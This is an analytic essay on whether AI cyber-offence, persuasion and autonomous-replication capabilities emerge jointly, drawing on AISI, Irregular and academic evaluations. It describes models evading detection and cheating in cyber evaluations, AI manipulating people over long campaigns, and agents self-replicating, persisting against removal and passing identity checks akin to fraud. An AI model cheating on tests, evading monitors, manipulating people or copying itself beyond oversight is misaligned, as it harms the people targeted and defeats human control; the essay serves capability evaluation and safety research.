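The AI safety researcher Nate Soares makes the strongest claim for joint arrival. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), he predicts a "sharp left turn", when AI systems begin to work very well in domains far from their training. He guesses that some team's AI will master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the whole world almost on its own, probably without specific training for its most skilled feats. He compares this to human evolution, which did not need to select for good rocket engineers before people could reach the moon.

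His reason is that many different kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully. He compares these lessons to the laws of arithmetic, which are simple but cover countless facts. He concludes that good capabilities form "something like an attractor well", and that a system will fall into it if developers push it far enough. If he is right, low scores in psychology and bioengineering would give little assurance of safety once a model began to generalise in this way.

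Soares also reports a common objection that before a small team builds an AI that can master biotechnology and engineering, a larger body, such as a government, will surely have one that is somewhat worse at both. On this view the abilities could still rise together, but not without warning. So someone can also expect visible precursors without expecting the abilities to arrive separately.

Soares replies that evolution, the one real example of intelligence developing, did produce a sharp break. With machines, people fly faster and higher than other animals and carry more cargo. His critics answer that evolution was not a clever designer, that humans may not have been so far above the earlier trend, or that culture caused the break. The point about culture is close to Hanson's view that people pulled ahead by accumulating insights and passing them on. Soares does not resolve the dispute,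 and a single example that both sides can explain is weak evidence.

A reader commenting on Soares's essay argues that capabilities with a shared structure need not arrive at the same time. Matter and energy are fundamentally the same thing, so someone before the industrial revolution might have predicted that people who mastered vast amounts of energy would soon create vast amounts of matter. They did not, because making even a little matter takes an enormous amount of energy. The reader was discussing scientific reasoning and the coherent pursuit of goals, but the point applies equally to hacking and persuasion. Even if both come from the same core, one may require far more of it than the other.

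Morris and colleagues take a position between the two arguments. They expect profiles to stay jagged, but they describe generality as a measurable floor of ability that can give early warning of spikes even while other abilities lag. If they are right, a rise in general scores is a reason to retest every dangerous competence, including those on which the previous model did badly. A developer could not predict from the floor alone which competence will spike first, or how soon.

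## Uneven results within cyber offence

OpenAI gives each model a single rating for cyber offence, but a model can earn the top rating, Critical, either by building exploits or by carrying out a whole attack. A person who is excellent at the first may be poor at the second. If language models are uneven in the same way, cyber offence is a set of distinct skills, and it is more plausible that it could advance without persuasion or replication advancing too. If all its parts improve together, that is weaker evidence that dangerous capabilities share a common core, because two kinds of hacking have more in common with each other than with changing someone's mind.

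### The skills that evaluators separate

Vulnerability research is the search for flaws in software. Reverse engineering means working out how a program operates without its source code. Web security concerns websites and the services behind them, and cryptography concerns the codes that protect data. Evasion means avoiding detection by security tools. A long attack on a network may draw on all of these, and the attacker also has to plan it and recover when a step fails.

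Evaluators divide offensive cyber skills in different ways. Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, sorts its short challenges into network attack, vulnerability research and evasion. Its *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* puts both reverse engineering and cryptography under vulnerability research. AISI lists reverse engineering and web exploitation as separate skills covered by its short tasks. These divisions resemble the specialisms of security professionals, but the abilities of a model that learned from the writings of every specialist at once won't necessarily divide the same way.

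Most of the short tasks are self-contained capture-the-flag challenges. AISI grades its own at four levels: "technical non-expert", apprentice, practitioner and expert. Each challenge needs only one or two skills, so repeated failures on web tasks are fairly direct evidence of a weakness in web security. But AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* notes that real attacks require dozens of linked steps across many machines.

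AISI therefore also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent can attempt a long attack without harming anyone. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes the first two. "The Last Ones" is a 32-step attack on a company's network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. "Cooling Tower" is a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Ranges are more realistic than short tasks, but failures on them are harder to interpret. An agent that stops at step 20 may lack one specialist skill, or it may have lost track of its plan.

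### Level on short tasks, apart on long ones

In April 2026, AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level short tasks. No model could complete any of these before April 2025. On the easier apprentice-level tasks, Mythos Preview completed more than 85%, about the same as GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and other leading models, according to UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* Yet it was the first model to finish The Last Ones, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

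A single ability could produce this pattern, without a separate talent for long attacks. When every leading model passes most of the easy tasks, a better model can score only slightly higher. The gap can be much larger on a long attack because small differences in reliability add up over many steps. The models are also closer in completed steps than in finished attacks. Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, while Opus 4.6 completed 16 on average but never finished an attack.

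Mythos Preview did not finish Cooling Tower in April because it got stuck in the part of the range that consists of ordinary office computing, so the run barely tested its skill with industrial equipment. An evaluator who saw only the final score might have recorded a weakness in industrial systems. This is an example of the bottleneck rule, in which a weakness in one skill produces a low score that is attributed to another.

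By May, AISI had tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, and AISI reported no success for it on Cooling Tower. The two models were much closer on the six longest of AISI's short tasks, where Mythos Preview had a perfect record. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and the sixth once AISI lifted a tight computing limit.

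Ten runs per model are too few to establish that Mythos Preview was better at long attacks. The standard 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is 7% to 65% for a model with 3 successes in 10, and 26% to 88% for one with 6. If two equally good models had nine successes between them, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 6 to 3 about 37% of the time. The same is true of the two versions of Mythos Preview, which also scored 3 and 6. A result of 3 against 0 in ten runs each is only slightly stronger evidence of a difference, since chance would produce a split that uneven about one time in five.

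More runs would narrow these intervals but would still cover only the same two networks. A model might do well on The Last Ones because that network happens to suit it, and more runs there would not reveal this. Such scores also depend on the computing budget, and AISI has found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations.

### From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra

Irregular has compared OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, with GPT-6 Astra, released that September, on three sets of tests. FrontierCyber uses current software and hardware that anyone can buy or download. Irregular gives the model an objective that a program can verify, plants no flaws, and does not say where to look. CyScenarioBench consists of long, multi-stage attacks. The "atomic" challenges are short tasks with one objective each.

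| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| Atomic, network attack | 94% | 100% |
| Atomic, vulnerability research | 85% | 100% |
| Atomic, evasion | 51% | 52% |

Both columns come from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Irregular gave both models the same 226 FrontierCyber challenges, and Sol solved 34 while Astra solved 86. Its earlier report on Sol used 197 FrontierCyber challenges, and 11 CyScenarioBench scenarios instead of 10, so the figures for those two benchmarks are not comparable. In that report Sol scored 98%, 91% and 56% on the three kinds of atomic challenge, four to six points higher than in the later one, so a difference of a few points on these short tasks means little.

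Sol's scores on FrontierCyber are almost flat across the first three levels of difficulty. Irregular estimates the difficulty of each challenge before the models attempt it, and below the elite level those estimates had almost no predictive value for Sol. The challenges probably looked hard to the evaluators for reasons other than the ones that stopped Sol, rather than Sol having unusual skill at hard problems or making strange errors on easy ones. For example, a target may look hard because an expert would need weeks to read its code, but a model can read code very quickly.

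The labels had some value, because Astra did far better on easy challenges than on the rest. If Astra could solve everything Sol could, then the challenges that Astra could solve but Sol could not made up 49% of the easy group, 15% of the medium group and 22% of the hard group. A single ability could explain these results if many easy challenges happened to be slightly too hard for Sol. It would count against this explanation if Sol had solved many challenges that Astra could not, but percentages for whole groups of challenges cannot show whether that happened.

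The atomic results look like better evidence for distinct skills. Astra's scores on network attack and vulnerability research rose to the maximum, while its evasion score was about the same as Sol's. Sol's predecessor, GPT-5.5, had scored 54% on evasion in Irregular's earlier report, so three models in a row scored between 51% and 56%, with plenty of room to improve.

A rough calculation shows how far evasion fell behind. In the simplest statistical models with a single ability, a gain in ability multiplies the odds of success (successes per failure) by the same factor on every task. On CyScenarioBench, the score rose from 27% to 59%, which multiplied the odds by 3.9. The same factor would have raised the evasion score from 51% to about 80%, but Astra scored 52%.

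That calculation assumes that the tasks within each group are equally hard. If a model nearly always succeeds on half of the evasion tasks and nearly always fails on the other half, even a large gain in ability may hardly change the average. There are also only 22 atomic challenges across the three groups. Astra solved 20 of them at least once, and the two it never solved must both be evasion tasks because it averaged 100% in the other two groups. Sol had solved all 22 at least once in the earlier report. If the set was the same, Sol had some success on two evasion tasks where Astra had none, though a single lucky attempt at each would have been enough.

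Evasion plausibly lags because an agent that sets off a silent alarm may never find out, which makes evasion harder to practise than writing exploits. If so, the two skills will stay separated in time for as long as developers lack a good way to give models that feedback.

### Writing exploits

Scores can differ widely even within one narrow skill. *ExploitBench* (2026) tests whether models can write exploits for 41 already fixed flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the programs in web pages. Google has spent years hardening V8 and pays outside researchers $10,000 for the first working exploit of each such flaw. The benchmark scores each attempt by the level of control it achieves, from limited control within V8 to running any code the attacker chooses.

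In May 2026, the publicly available models reached only the lower levels, except for one that went higher in a single case. An unreleased preview model reached the top level on 18 of the 41 flaws. A test that counted only complete exploits would have given most of the public models a score of zero.

Four months later, OpenAI reported a score of 100% for GPT-6 Astra. The previous model had scored 78.5%, according to the technology writer Alex Goryachev. These scores may not be comparable with those from May, since MindFort, a security company, says the test has 20 flaws instead of 41.

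OpenAI also made a new version of the benchmark from flaws made public between June and August 2026. The software company Anaconda reports that Astra scored about 39% on this version, while Sol scored about 11% and produced nearly twice as much output. On ExploitGym, another benchmark for writing exploits, Astra scored 42.4%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*.

Astra's score fell by 61 points when OpenAI replaced older flaws with newer ones, although both sets tested the same skill. That drop is larger than the 48-point gap between Astra's evasion score and its scores on the other atomic challenges. The newer flaws may be harder to exploit, or the model's training data may have described the older ones. Either way, a gap of 50 or 60 points between two cyber tests is weak evidence that they measure different abilities.

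### Zero Energy

AISI's newest range, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its design. The work took five months, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). In each of AISI's earlier ranges, the designers left a weak route for the model to find. Zero Energy has stronger defences and no such route.

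AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it completed, and an unrelated fault cut its twelfth short. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every run. The median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

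On a range with one network and one goal, a small improvement can take a model from failing nearly every time to succeeding nearly every time, if it makes the model just strong enough to get through. A change from no successes to only successes therefore does not necessarily show a new ability. On CyScenarioBench, which has ten scenarios, the gap was smaller, with Sol scoring 27% and Astra 59%. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI also thinks Sol might have succeeded with more time, a bigger budget or different instructions.

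The models' methods may matter more than their success rate. They formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. Chemists, and programmers tracking down difficult bugs, work in much the same way, so this part of Astra's success probably comes from an ability that is useful far outside cyber offence. The models also used specialist knowledge of operating systems, network protocols and cryptography, which would be of little use in planning a persuasion campaign.

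The conditions were easier than those of a real attack. AISI tested the models without the cyber safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use. The network had automated protection, but no people or AI systems were monitoring it and responding. Zorz (2026) adds in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that one set of Windows protections was off for technical reasons and that the systems lacked the latest security updates. The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users.

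AISI also misconfigured the network, which gave the models more initial access than intended. They had no login details but started in roughly the position of an attacker who already has a foothold inside. Zero Energy is therefore a better test of moving through a network than of breaking into one. AISI plans to test the two skills separately in the next version, with one starting point outside the network and one inside. That could show whether some models are better at breaking in and others at moving around.

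AISI and Irregular tested Astra on different kinds of target, so their results do not necessarily conflict. Irregular found that Astra could not break into fully hardened targets, while AISI found that it could take over a hardened network every time. A FrontierCyber challenge is usually an attack on one product and may have no known solution. A network has many parts, and an attacker needs only one workable route through them. Attacking a single hardened product may simply be harder, in which case one ability explains both results, or it may require a different ability that Astra has less of. Neither test can show which explanation is right, because each covers only one kind of target.

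### Distinct skills or one ability

If all of cyber offence depended on one ability, models should rank in about the same order on every test that can distinguish them. A better model's lead might vary in size, but the model should rarely be behind. If the skills were distinct, some pairs of models should rank in a different order on different tests, with one better at web security, for example, and the other at cryptography.

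Astra scored higher than Sol on every measure above except evasion, where they tied, and the elite challenges, where both scored zero. A single ability would explain this pattern well, but so would several abilities that OpenAI improved at the same time, for example by training the model on many kinds of cyber task. Comparing models from different companies, trained on different data, would be a better test, because two models from the same company, one larger and later than the other, are less likely to each lead on different tasks.

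The blog dualuse tested two Chinese models that anyone can download, DeepSeek v4 Pro and GLM 5.1, on breaking into ten simulated systems, and found that they approached the work differently. If a system counts as solved when either model succeeded, the pair did as well as Claude Opus 4.7, a leading closed model. The two models may have complementary strengths, but the pair also had twice the computing budget, and a second attempt by one model would also tend to raise its score. A model that succeeds half the time on every system would succeed at least once in two independent attempts 75% of the time. To show complementary strengths, the pair would have to beat two attempts by the better model.

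The evidence best fits a large shared ability plus some narrower skills that can lag behind it. The shared ability could be general problem solving, or the knowledge of computers that every kind of hacking needs. Only general problem solving would also improve persuasion, and scores from cyber tests alone cannot distinguish the two. Evasion is the skill most likely to lag, but the evidence comes from one company's small set of tasks.

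Most of the other gaps closed quickly. Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower until AISI tested the later checkpoint about a month afterwards. Sol never solved Zero Energy, but Astra, released about two months later, always did. Gaps between developers have narrowed too. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best downloadable models performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. For most of 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months.

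Some of this narrowing is an illusion caused by easy tests. Sol's scores on network attack and vulnerability research were nine points apart. Astra's were equal only because it got full marks on both, so a harder test might have shown the gap growing. Evaluators often run into this limit. David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, says in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) that his company's agents beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks.

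Evasion is also the skill the ranges have tested least. On The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, agents were not penalised for setting off alarms, and nobody monitored Zero Energy. Astra could therefore succeed on every run without being much better than Sol at staying hidden from a human security team. AISI intends to build ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses. If the next models keep improving at everything else but fail on these ranges because defenders catch them, there will be much stronger evidence that evasion is a separate skill.

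## Persuasion compared with general ability

If models get better at both persuasion and hacking as their general ability increases, specialist knowledge of computers is unlikely to be the common cause. But if persuasion hardly improves with general ability, it may be a distinct competence.

### How researchers measure persuasion

In a typical experiment, people rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. Some then talk to a model that argues for the statement. Others, the control group, have no such conversation or chat about something neutral. Everyone rates the statement again, and the researchers compare the averages:

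persuasive effect = average final rating after persuasion − average final rating in the control group

If the two groups end at 60 and 50, the effect is 10 percentage points.

A perfect agent would score 100% on a hacking test by finding the hidden string every time, but no persuader could bring everyone to 100 on an opinion scale, because some people won't be persuaded by anyone. Someone who starts at 85 can move only 15 points. An average effect of 10 points might mean that everyone shifted slightly or that a few people changed their minds completely. The effect can even be negative if the argument hardens people's opposition.

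Some researchers instead report the rise in the share of people who support a policy. That figure is also in percentage points, but it counts only people who start supporting the policy, so it is not comparable with an average shift on the 0–100 scale.

### What made models more persuasive in 2025

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, Science, 2025) reports the largest experiment so far. Several of the researchers work at AISI. The team had 76,977 people in the UK each talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political positions, for nine minutes on average. The models ranged from one small enough to run on a laptop to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, then among the most advanced. For each conversation, the team randomly gave the model one of eight instructions, such as to tell stories, to appeal to the person's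 moral values or simply to be as persuasive as possible.

Hackenburg and colleagues estimated how much each change to a model added to its persuasive effect:

| Change | Gain (points) | Effect without it (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 | 10.6 |
| OpenAI's newer post-training of GPT-4o | 3.5 | 8.6 |
| Choosing the most persuasive of several replies, open models | 2.3 | 7.3 |
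| The same method, commercial models | 0.6 | 9.8 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 | 8.3 |
| Information about the person | 0.4 | 8.5 |

To isolate the effect of scale, the researchers gave open models of different sizes the same conversational training. Among these models, each tenfold increase in computing power added 1.8 points. Among commercial models, whose developers use different post-training, they found no reliable effect of scale (0.3 points, 95% interval −1.2 to 1.9).

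The researchers also tried two kinds of post-training aimed at persuasion. Training models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations made no significant difference. The other method used a reward model, a second model trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. The persuading model drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and the system sent the one predicted to shift opinion most. This method raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

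Personalisation mattered less than many people had feared. The models received the person's starting opinion and reasons, and sometimes their age, politics and other details, but no method of using this information added more than a point to the persuasive effect. The number of factual claims mattered far more, explaining 44% of the variation in that effect across all conditions and 75% among the commercial models.

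### Accuracy fell as persuasion rose

Hackenburg and colleagues used a language model with web search to check 466,769 claims, and compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. This model rated 81% of the claims as accurate. But the instruction to use facts, which made models more persuasive, also made them less accurate. In the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% under the other instructions to 62%. That version was also about 12.5 percentage points less accurate overall than the less persuasive August 2024 version.

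False claims seem to have been a by-product of saying more. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, it made more false claims but was not significantly more persuasive.

Among the open models with identical conversational training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate, but post-training for persuasion affected the two differently. The reward model raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered accuracy by 2.2, while imitation raised accuracy by 4.9 points and left persuasion roughly unchanged.

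### Whether the effect of scale is small

Newer post-training made GPT-4o 3.5 points more persuasive, slightly more than the 3.2 points that Hackenburg and colleagues predict from a hundredfold increase in computing power. This is evidence against the idea that hacking and persuasion share a single core ability that grows with computing power, since persuasion would then depend heavily on scale. If narrow training matters that much more than general growth, a developer could make a model very persuasive without making it better at hacking. The two abilities could then probably emerge at different times as well.

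The GPT-4o comparison is weak evidence for this, because OpenAI has not disclosed what it changed, and the newer version may have been better at many things. The reward model is cleaner evidence because it only chooses among replies the persuading model has already written, which leaves that model's other abilities unchanged. But choosing the best of 12 attempts would help a hacking agent too, so the gain may come from making better use of an ability the model already had.

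Scale also matters more than the table suggests. The largest model was trained with about 64,000 times as much computation as the smallest. Over that range, the fitted line rises by about 7.6 points, which is most of the effect that the best models achieved.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a persuasive effect of 4.7 points for ordinary people and 8.3 for elite debaters, including four world champions. If the two studies are roughly comparable, the 1.6-point gain from a tenfold increase in computing power is nearly half the gap between ordinary people and elite debaters.

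The same study shows how much the choice of scale matters. The models beat ordinary people by a modest-sounding 8.2 points, but the standard deviation among individual human persuaders of the same class was only about 0.7 points. The z-score method behind the jaggedness index would therefore place the models more than 11 standard deviations above the human average, far beyond the suggested limit of 3.

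### Whether human attitudes limit the results

Persuasive skill may rise steeply with general ability, while people's reluctance to change their minds makes the measured effect smaller. The 2026 study provides some evidence for this. The models' lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people who began fairly opposed to the statement, but only 3.7 points among those who already leaned towards it and so had less room to move.

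But the models in the 2025 experiment had not reached a hard limit. When Hackenburg and colleagues combined the settings they expected to work best, the average effect was 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for a typical setting, and it rose to 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed. They also tested whether the gains from scale were levelling off, and a curve predicted the results no better than a straight line.

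That line does imply diminishing returns. It plots persuasion against the logarithm of computing power, so each further point requires roughly four times as much computation. Persuasion could also reach a limit above 16 points, where there is little data.

Even if persuasion had no limit, progress in it would look different from progress in hacking. A persuasion experiment averages over thousands of people with different opinions and temperaments, so it is unlikely to show a jump like the one on Zero Energy. The same improvement in a model might raise the persuasion result by only a point or two. A single ability could therefore produce both gradual gains in persuasion and a sudden jump in hacking.

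### Whether newer models persuade more

For the 2026 study, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues collected 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, beat the elite debaters by 4.6 points, although the debaters had chosen the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The models also beat professional fundraisers by 5.9 points. When participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, Claude Opus 4.6 increased donations by 21.3 pence per person, compared with 6.6 pence for the fundraisers.

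The 2026 models, which were always told to use facts, had an average effect of 13.9 points in the first two of the four experiments. The 2025 models had averaged 10.6 points when told to use facts. The difference may be due to the newer models, but the later conversations were also longer and covered ten issues that the debaters had picked as the easiest to argue.

The models' advantage seems to come mainly from speed and volume. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the models to human length and speed, their lead over the best humans, debaters who had trained against the AI, fell from 4.1 points to zero, and the models' factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Even weak language models write quickly, so part of the advantage may have little to do with reasoning.

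*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) allows a better comparison across generations because both of its experiments included Grok 4. Chen, Kalla and Le tested models on 19,145 people and two American issues, the minimum wage and college tuition for illegal immigrants. Their main measure was the share of people who took the model's side. The table gives each model's lead over Grok 4 in percentage points, averaged over the two issues in the earlier experiment and pooled across issues and sides in the later one.

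| Developer | Earlier model | Lead | Later model | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.9 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 | −0.4 | GPT-5 | 3.8 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.8 | Gemini 3 | 2.9 |

Later models from all three developers did better against the same competitor. The margins of error are several points wide, and the second experiment included only people who initially disagreed with the model, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

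General ability predicts the order of models within a generation much less well. Grok 4 came last in the later experiment and at or near the bottom in the earlier one. Yet its developer, xAI, had reported that it scored 50.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge. That was about twice the score of a leading OpenAI model released three months earlier. Claude models led both experiments. How a developer trains its models to converse may matter more for persuasion than how much they know.

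The ranking also depends on the instructions. In their later study, Chen and colleagues told some models to use facts, the instruction that had worked best in the 2025 experiment. This made Claude and Grok more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0. GPT-5 was the most persuasive of the four models with a plain instruction and the least persuasive with the factual one.

They also found that citing sources and numbers had almost no association with persuasion, while urging people to take some action, such as signing a petition, had a strong one. This is difficult to reconcile with the view that models persuade mainly by presenting many facts. But the association does not show that urging action persuades people, because models may do it more often when the person already seems to be changing their mind.

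Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicted in 2023 that AI would become superhuman at persuasion "well before it is superhuman at general intelligence". This implies that the two abilities are separable in time. The results are consistent with part of his prediction, since models now beat experts at persuasion by text. But more capable generations of models also tend to persuade more, so persuasion has not developed entirely independently of general ability.

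### The same models at hacking and persuasion

Shanghai AI Lab tested the same ten models on persuasion and cyber offence in its risk report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), so the two abilities can be compared directly. In the hacking test, the models attacked systems with known flaws. In the persuasion tests, they tried to change another language model's opinion or its vote.

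Doubao-Seed-1.8 was the most successful model at changing votes, at 94.4%. Seed-OSS-36B, a fairly small open model, reached 91.7%. GPT-5.2 had the second-highest hacking score but was the worst at changing votes, at 65.3%.

Hacking and persuasion look separable in the ten models' test scores. The published hacking scores have a correlation of about −0.2 with success at changing votes and almost exactly zero with the average shift in opinion, while the two persuasion measures have a correlation of about 0.5 with each other. The report's text and table are inconsistent about attacks on defended systems, but the correlations between hacking and persuasion are still 0.1 or less when those attacks are left out.

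However, a comparison of only ten models could easily miss a true correlation of 0.5. GPT-5.2 may also have been less willing to manipulate rather than less able. A language model is a poor substitute for a human target, since developers train models to be agreeable. In Shanghai AI Lab's earlier experiments with people, on nine controversial topics, models that were stronger overall were more persuasive. Those results are more relevant to the danger, but they don't show whether cyber ability in particular predicts persuasion.

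### Why developers treat persuasion differently

OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025 rather than moving it to the list of research categories, where it put autonomous replication. It now relies on its published rules for model behaviour, limits on the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would look for violations by monitoring how people use the models after release.

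Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its own framework as a critical capability level in September 2025. Google DeepMind (2026) says it wants to track models that people could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour. Its tests measure how well a model manipulates people and how readily it tries to. Participants state their views, then either talk to a model or have no contact with an AI. In some cases, researchers explicitly instruct the model to steer participants. They then measure participants' attitudes and behaviour.

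Neither company's reason depends on whether persuasion is a distinct ability. OpenAI objects that the risks do not meet its criteria, and a 14-point shift in a survey falls far short of demonstrating harm as severe as those criteria require. But monitoring can only detect campaigns that have already begun. OpenAI cannot use it to determine how much more persuasive a new model is before release, or whether persuasion rose along with GPT-6 Astra's cyber ability.

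### One conversation and a long campaign

Almost all of this evidence concerns single conversations, whose effects fade. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the models' effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Human persuaders no longer had a detectable effect on attitudes, and neither the models nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on new donations.

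An AI trying to gain lasting control over someone would probably need to interact with them many times. It would have to remember what it had said, gain the person's trust, notice when they grew suspicious and decide when to ask for something. To manipulate an organisation, it would also have to work out who makes the decisions and keep its stories to different people consistent. These tasks depend heavily on planning, and weak planning also limits long cyber attacks.

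A single conversation may require much less planning. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) describes a game in which the persuader must choose which facts to reveal to someone who has particular values and only partial information about several proposals. Planning with theory of mind means working out what others know and want, then choosing one's moves accordingly. The paper concludes that models can persuade people without this kind of planning.

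The modest effect of scale on persuasion in short conversations doesn't tell us much about the risk of long campaigns. If poor planning is what currently prevents models from manipulating people for months, better planning could sharply increase that ability while barely raising persuasion scores in a nine-minute conversation. Better planning would also help an agent trying to replicate, which may need to win people's cooperation along the way. Researchers have yet to test whether repeated conversations with the same person sustain the persuasive effect or increase it.

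## Autonomous replication and the skills it combines

An agent that spread copies of itself across the internet would need some of the abilities that evaluators test as cyber offence and some that they test as persuasion. It would also need money and a lot of ordinary skill at setting up computers. Replication combines these requirements, but it can look like a separate competence that lags behind the rest because models are much better at meeting some of them than others.

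### The four parts of replication

AISI built a benchmark called RepliBench to measure the skills that autonomous replication requires. An agent has to obtain machines powerful enough to run a language model. It also has to obtain the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, because a copy cannot work without them. It then has to run the copy on the new machine and persist there, which means keeping its access when something breaks or someone tries to remove it.

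How hard each part is, and which skills it takes, depends on the circumstances:

| Part | Skills it may take | What makes it easier |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining computing resources | Getting money and passing identity checks, or breaking into machines | Someone lends the agent a machine |
| Obtaining weights | Getting past a developer's security | The developer has published the weights |
| Running a copy | Installing software on unfamiliar hardware | The copy is small or comes with launch scripts |
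| Persisting | Staying hidden, repairing faults, paying bills | Nobody is looking for the copy |

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, gives two examples of RepliBench tasks: buying computing power from a cloud provider and passing the identity checks that financial services require. The second task is closer to fraud than to programming, because an AI has no identity of its own to prove.

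The skills an agent needs to replicate also depend on what it copies. Qwen3.5-122B, a downloadable Chinese model, has about 119 gigabytes of weights. But *Personality self-replicators*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, points out that text files of around 50 kilobytes define agents such as those built with OpenClaw, a framework for long-running agents. Such an agent could spread by copying only the text and connecting it to whatever model is available, without stealing or moving any weights. If the copies relied on a company's model, though, they would all stop working when the company cut off access.

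### RepliBench scores

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best early result on RepliBench came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 Anthropic model, which scored above 50% on 15 of the benchmark's 20 task families. A task counts as passed if any of ten attempts succeeds, so a model that succeeds on only 7% of attempts would pass more often than not. This is a sensible way to test whether a model can do something at all, but an agent in the real world may not get ten attempts, because a failed one can alert the people it is trying to deceive.

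AISI has since tracked 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on average, and by summer 2025 two models averaged more than 60%. This average could rise a long way while success at one essential part of replication stayed near zero, so it is weak evidence of how close any model was to replicating.

In the third quarter of 2025, the five best models did well at obtaining computing power and money, but struggled to get copies running on new machines and to keep access to them. AISI judged that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete these steps in sequence without anyone noticing. It added in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that even a perfect RepliBench score would not necessarily mean a model could replicate. The tasks are simplified, and the benchmark never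 tests all the steps in one run.

### The Fudan experiments

Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai had already reported in December 2024 that two models could replicate themselves. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* describes agents they built on Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, which anyone can download. They told each agent to replicate itself as a running instance on the local device. The Llama agent succeeded in 5 of 10 trials and the Qwen agent in 9 of 10.

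Some of the failures were basic misunderstandings. In three trials, the Llama agent did not know how to replicate. One mistake was overlooking that a copy needs its own running language model. In another failed trial, an agent suspected that two programs were in conflict and shut down its own model.

The announcement was surprising because OpenAI and Google had tested stronger models and reported little risk of replication. In a follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) suggested that the companies' tests had not shown their models' full abilities. The Fudan scaffold made the model plan three steps ahead and state what it still lacked. With it, 11 of 32 systems replicated at least once in ten trials, and the best did so in seven.

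A better scaffold is part of the explanation, but the Fudan task was also easier than replication in the wild. Each agent started with its own weights, its program code and scripts for launching the model. In the 2025 experiments, it had to copy itself to a second simulated machine, which already had a suitable processor. The instructions included valid login details and the address of the service that provided the machine. The agent still had to work out the order of the steps and notice that its list of required software was incomplete. The experiments therefore did test whether an agent could run a copy of itself, but they hardly tested whether it could obtain computing resources or weights.

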